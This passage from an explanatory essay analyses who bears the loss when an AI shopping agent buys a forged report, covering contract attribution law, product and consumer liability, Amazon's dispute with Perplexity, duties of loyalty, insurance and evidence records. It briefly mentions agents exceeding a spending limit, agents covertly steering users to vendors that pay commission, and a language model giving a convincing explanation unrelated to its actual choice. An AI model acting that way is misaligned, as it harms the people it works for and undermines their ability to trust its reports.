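Courts normally attribute what a program does to the person or company that uses it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about 812 Canadian dollars to a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds for bereavement fares. The airline had argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal disagreed.

The same principle applies to programs that make contracts. Every American state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. As enacted in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14*, the act lets two programs form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions. New York has its own law on electronic signatures. A federal statute also recognises contracts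 made by programs if their actions are legally attributable to the person to be bound. The EU and the UK have no statute specifically on this, so their courts apply ordinary contract law.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024 and has published it with an official guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). The Model Law binds nobody until a country enacts it. Under Article 7, the two sides can agree on how to attribute a program's actions. If they haven't, an action is attributed to whoever uses the program for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. The guide lists several factors that help identify the user, including who deployed the program, who controlled its settings and who benefited. In the car example, all three indicate that the user is the principal. They would be less clear if the provider had set the agent to favour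 vendors that paid the provider a commission.

Attribution makes the principal the buyer of the report, so an honest garage could demand its 100 euros. But it doesn't settle who pays in the end. A forger can't use the rule to keep the money, because fraud generally lets the victim cancel the contract. The Model Law also leaves any claim against the agent provider to other laws.

### When the agent makes a mistake

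The American statute lets people undo only some mistakes. The Maine Legislature's *Maine Revised Statutes* allow an individual to undo their own error in dealing with another person's program if that program gave no chance to prevent or correct it. This rule could help someone who types 11 instead of 1 on a garage's website, but it doesn't clearly help someone whose own agent orders eleven reports.

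The buyer must also report the error promptly, return what they received and not have benefited from it. This is easy with an unopened box of dog food but hard with information, because a buyer who has read a report can't give back what they learned.

Outside this rule, the general law of mistake applies, and it usually helps the mistaken party only if the other side knew or should have known about the mistake. Article 8 of the Model Law, which countries may leave out, is similar. A party can't rely on a program's action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. If a misplaced decimal point makes an agent offer 10,000 euros for a 100-euro report, the garage couldn't hold the principal to the offer. If the agent offers 140 euros when its secret limit is 100, the garage has no reason to suspect anything,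 and the principal probably has to pay.

It is harder to say what a party "knew" when both sides are programs. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange led programs to trade at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades, and Singapore's highest court held that it had no right to. The majority asked what the programmer of B2C2's software had known when writing it, and found no intention to exploit a mistake. That software always gave the same output for the same input. The test would be much harder to apply to a language model, which may respond to a situation no programmer considered.

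### What each party would owe

The vendor owes the most because it promised an inspection and lied about having done one. The principal can claim the 3,000 euros lost on the car as well as the fee. In English law, the vendor can't reduce the claim by arguing that the victim was careless.

The claim would be weaker if the car had only a 0.3 probability of a defect, as in the original example, because the principal would then have bought it without any report. A claim for fraud usually depends on what would have happened without the lie, and here the principal would have lost the 3,000 euros anyway. A claim for breach of contract depends on what would have happened if the vendor had kept its promise. An honest inspection would probably have found the defect, so the principal could still recover the 3,000 euros through this claim.

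The *agent provider* didn't forge anything, so the principal has to show that the provider did its own job badly. The principal could plausibly show this if the mandate required a registered garage and the agent never checked the register, but not if the forgery would have fooled a careful human buyer. Providers also try to limit their liability by contract. Proskauer found that the terms for early AI devices disclaimed responsibility for what the devices did and required users to cover claims arising from using them.

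Consumer law restricts how far a provider can limit its liability. In the EU, digital services must match the contract and what a consumer can reasonably expect, even if the consumer pays with personal data instead of money. Unfair standard terms don't bind consumers, but each country's law decides whether consumers can claim damages. In the UK, a service provider must use reasonable care and skill. It can't exclude that duty, but it may be able to limit its liability to the price of the service if the limit is fair. If an agent costs 20 pounds a month, that limit could leave the user with most of the loss from a bad deal.

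Product-liability law won't help much. A new EU directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It covers injury, damage to property and destroyed data, but not purely financial losses like this one. It also excludes information as such, so the forged report isn't a defective product. The EU's highest court reached a similar result in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader who did so was injured. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

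British product-liability law dates from 1987. It doesn't clearly cover software, and it doesn't compensate purely financial losses. The Law Commission has been reviewing it since 2025. The European Commission withdrew a proposal on liability for AI in 2025. The EU's AI Act regulates companies that build and use AI, but it doesn't itself give a cheated buyer a right to compensation.

The *marketplace* is usually only an intermediary, but it can become responsible if it hides this from the buyer. In *Wathelet* (2016), the EU's highest court held that a Belgian garage could be treated as the seller of a second-hand car because it hadn't properly told the buyer it was selling for a private owner. EU law also requires all but small marketplaces to collect a trader's name, address, identification and payment details before letting it sell to consumers. If a marketplace failed to do this and the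 buyer couldn't find the vendor as a result, the buyer could claim compensation from the marketplace. Since April 2025, British law has required platforms to take reasonable steps against fake reviews, which would matter if forged ratings had led the agent to the vendor.

The *payment company* would normally return no more than the fee. KSL's *Your AI can shop for you*, a Utah broadcaster's report from October 2026, notes that American rules let customers dispute unauthorised card charges and certain billing errors. But several large banks warn that customers may have to pay if an agent they authorised misunderstood them. A signed payment authorisation would make it even harder to claim that a purchase was unauthorised. A card network's dispute process might refund the 100 euros because the vendor never did the inspection, but no card company would be involved if the agent paid in a stablecoin.

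Under an unusual exception in Britain, a credit card company is jointly liable for a seller's breach of contract or misrepresentation when someone uses the card to buy an item priced above £100 and up to £30,000. The company can owe much more than the price of the item. A 100-euro report falls just below the £100 threshold, so the card company owes nothing under this rule. If the report had cost £101, the company could also owe the loss on the car, provided the agent paid the vendor directly. Paying through an intermediary can break the legal link between the card company and the seller.

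| Party | What the principal might recover | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | €3,100 | Finding it, and whether it can pay |
| Agent provider | From nothing to €3,100 | Proving carelessness, and limits in the contract |
| Marketplace | Usually nothing | It isn't the seller |
| Payment company | €100 | The rules mostly cover the payment, not its consequences |

If the principal can find the vendor only four times in ten, the claim is worth an average of 0.4 × 3,100 = 1,240 euros, assuming every vendor they find can pay. A refund of the fee in the other six cases adds an average of 60 euros, and the principal bears the remaining 1,800. In practice, four victims in ten would recover everything and six would recover only the fee.

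The principal might also have a claim against whoever sold the car. A dealer in the EU is liable for at least a year for defects present at delivery, even in second-hand cars. A private seller often isn't liable unless they lied. A car with a dealer's guarantee is therefore safer for someone relying on a stranger's report.

### Cases about providers and platforms

No court seems to have decided a case like the forged report. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) describes a discrimination case against Workday, which makes software that screens job applicants. A court let the claims proceed on the theory that Workday was legally an agent of the employers that used its software. The ruling shows that a provider can face a claim directly as well as through its customers, though it doesn't establish that Workday is liable.

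Under a California law called AB 316, in force since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't avoid liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own. The person suing still has to prove the rest of the case.

The best-known dispute is about whether an agent may use an online shop at all. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an assistant that can shop for the user. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. The user's own browser exchanges all the data with Amazon. Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products weren't welcome, and Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon block it.

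Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under American and Californian laws against computer hacking, over its assistant's access to Amazon's site. In March 2026 a court ordered Perplexity to stop this access, but a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, lifted the order on 4 August. The law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without permission, and the judges held that the assistant was "a tool, not a person", so the user, not Perplexity, had accessed the site. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminals. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that on 10 September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to restore the ban.

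The ruling is narrow. It concerns an early order in the case, under two hacking laws, for software that communicates through the user's browser. A court might treat an agent differently if it runs on its provider's servers and contacts a shop directly. The judges expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

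Users themselves could face such claims. Commenting on McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue Perplexity's users, since they are the ones who accessed the site. He sees no easy answer. If any website could ban agents by contract, people would have to check that they had permission before every visit, but a site also needs some way to keep out unwanted software.

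Amazon has since turned to contract law. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon filed an amended complaint in September, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. At about the same time, Amazon blocked Meta's Muse and told customers that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had accepted. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says the agent can use passwords and payment methods without seeing them.

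An older case shows how much contract claims can matter. The company hiQ collected public data from LinkedIn profiles, and the Ninth Circuit held that this didn't break the hacking law. But a lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban. Anyone whose agent collects information from websites faces a similar risk, even if the information is public.

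### Who should bear the loss?

Since so much is unsettled, lawmakers can still choose who should bear such losses. One position is that users should bear the risk of delegating, because they choose the agent, write the mandate and get the benefit, while the seller can't see a private spending limit. Proskauer imagines an agent that is told to buy running shoes for under $100 and pays £250. If the user could cancel whenever an agent misunderstood, anyone who regretted a purchase could blame the software, and honest sellers would bear the cost.

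But users can't inspect a language model or repair it. The legal scholar Lauren Scholz, quoted in Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce*, argues that vague instructions don't show enough intention to support a contractual promise. "Find out whether this car is any good" might be too vague to bind someone to a particular price. The European Law Institute, an organisation of legal experts, has drafted model rules for consumers' digital assistants that take a middle course. An assistant's actions would not be fully attributed to a consumer if it departed from what people could reasonably expect (*ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II*, 2025). Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, objected that this could be unfair to traders. Her objection is strong when the seller is honest and had no way to notice the problem. In that case, the user could be bound to the seller but claim the loss back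 from the provider.

Others want providers to owe a *duty of loyalty*, as many human representatives do. This duty requires them to put the principal's interests first and forbids them from secretly taking money from the other side. In 2014, the UK Supreme Court ruled on a consultant who had negotiated the purchase of a Monte Carlo hotel and taken 10 million euros from the seller without properly telling the buyers. It held that the money belonged to the buyers. Under the same rule, a provider that secretly earned 15 euros for steering its user to a more expensive report would have to give that money to the user.

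Courts may not impose this duty on a provider without a new law. In 2025 the same court held that car dealers who arranged loans for their customers, and took commission from the lenders, owed the customers no duty of loyalty, because the dealers were plainly pursuing their own interests. (It still found one loan unfair, partly because the commission was 55% of the total cost of credit.) A provider that openly earns its money from sales fees could make the same argument. A strict duty would also be awkward when one company provides both the buyer's and the seller's agents, since a lawyer usually can't act for both sides of a deal without their consent. The European Law Institute's rules address conflicts of interest directly, which seems more workable than having courts decide whether a provider is more like a lawyer or a car dealer.

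Loyalty also wouldn't cover the forged report, because a perfectly loyal agent can still be fooled. A third position, which the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed for accidents, handles that loss better. It puts the loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. Suppose one report in 200 costs its buyer 3,100 euros, an average of 15.50 euros per report, and that checking the vendor's identity and registration would prevent half of this. A user would spend 20 minutes on the check, worth 6 euros at the earlier rate, to save an average of 7.75 euros. A marketplace could check the vendor once for 50 euros, which comes to 10 cents per report if the vendor sells 500. The marketplace should therefore make the check, and it has more reason to do so if it must cover the buyer's loss when it hasn't checked.

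Holding liable whoever could most easily have prevented a loss is difficult because that party changes from case to case. Only the user could have prevented an agent from buying a snowboard identical to one he already had. An agent's provider can best prevent payments above the limit, because ordinary code can block them. A trial to find out who could have prevented a 3,100-euro loss might cost more than the loss. Fixed rules, such as the British one for credit cards, are cruder but much cheaper to apply. The European Law Institute proposes a rule requiring providers to warn users about trading partners the providers know to be problematic, which seems sensible. Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission welcomed the institute's project but warned that some of its obligations could be rigid enough to hold back innovation.

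The last position is that *deposits or insurance should cover the loss*, so that victims don't have to find anyone to blame. At an average loss of 15.50 euros per report, an insurer that recovered the money from four vendors in ten would need to charge 9.30 euros per report, plus its own costs. Many car buyers would pay that. A deposit would have to be 3,100 euros to compensate the buyer, much more than the 905 needed to deter the fraud in the earlier example. Locking it up for a month at 5% a year would cost an honest garage about 12.90 euros, more than twice its profit on the report.

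Insurance works best when losses are independent, and losses from agents may not be. A forged report that fools one copy of a popular model may fool every copy. An insurer can easily pay for one such loss a day but perhaps not for 100,000 on the same day, which would cost 310 million euros. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies, though some insurers sell separate cover for AI errors. Full insurance also gives users and providers less reason to be careful. An insurer could reduce this problem by making the user pay the first few hundred euros of a loss or by charging careless providers more.

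Each of these positions suits a different kind of loss, so they conflict less than they seem to. An honest seller should be able to rely on a deal that looked normal. The provider should pay if its agent broke a limit that code could have enforced, or hid a commission. The marketplace should pay if it can't identify the vendor. Insurance is most useful for the remaining losses, such as those caused by a forger who showed a convincing identity card and then disappeared.

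### Keeping enough evidence

All of these rules need evidence. If the agent bought from an unregistered garage, the provider will want to know whether the principal asked for a registered one. If the vendor denies having promised an inspection, the principal needs the original offer. A useful record would contain:

1. the version of the mandate in force and any approvals;
2. the vendor's offer and the report exactly as delivered;
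3. the checks the agent made, with their results;
4. the version of the agent's software and model;
5. the payment receipt and a way to find the vendor's legal identity.

The agent's explanation of why it bought the report is much weaker evidence, because a language model can give a convincing reason that had nothing to do with its choice.

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose shared systems that could help determine who answers for an agent's deal. *Identity binding* would verify a person or company and link it to an agent, much as a licence plate links a car to its owner. An *agent identifier* would distinguish one running copy of a program from another, since two copies may work for different people. *Certification* would support claims about a copy, such as which tools it can use. The link between an agent and a verified person or company could be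 evidence that the agent made a contract for that principal.

Identification could also make vendors easier to find. If it raised the share of vendors that victims can find from four in ten to eight in ten, the average claim against the vendor would rise from 1,240 euros to 2,480. But the registered owner may be a shell company with no money, or someone whose identity a criminal stole.

Chan and colleagues also suggest ways to report incidents and reverse an agent's actions. Reports from ten clients could together expose a forger, even if each client had mistaken it for a careless garage. A payment can be reversed while someone is still holding it, but reversal can't make a buyer forget what they read or force a private seller to take back a car.

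Requiring agents to identify themselves adds paperwork and also lets shops block them or charge their users more. That is why Amazon wants agents to identify themselves and some providers would rather not. Users would more readily accept such a rule if it also limited what shops may do with the information.

The records can be very private. A purchase of car reports reveals little, but someone who buys information about a disease, a divorce or a new job may not want anyone to know. In England, people generally have six years to sue over a contract, so a provider that kept full records for that long would build up a detailed history of its users' worries. EU data-protection law requires companies to collect only the personal data they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. They may keep what they need for legal claims, but the law sets no fixed period for shopping records.

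Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the identity of whoever is behind an agent and reveal it only to authorised parties, for example in a legal dispute. A vendor might learn only that a real person is behind the agent. But the intermediary would be an attractive target for thieves and governments, and someone would have to decide who counts as authorised.

The principal could also keep the contents private by holding the full record and giving the intermediary only its *hash*, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. In a dispute, the principal would produce the record and anyone could check it against the hash. However, if the principal lost the file, they would lose the evidence.

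Hashes also make it easier to investigate false reports that an agent read but didn't buy. The agent must forget these reports, so it keeps no evidence that the vendor showed them. The marketplace could keep a hash of everything a vendor shows and require the vendor to keep the originals. An auditor could then ask for a sample and use the hashes to check that the vendor hadn't changed it. This would hardly be worth the trouble for one-cent answers, where the only practical remedy may be to stop buying from that vendor.
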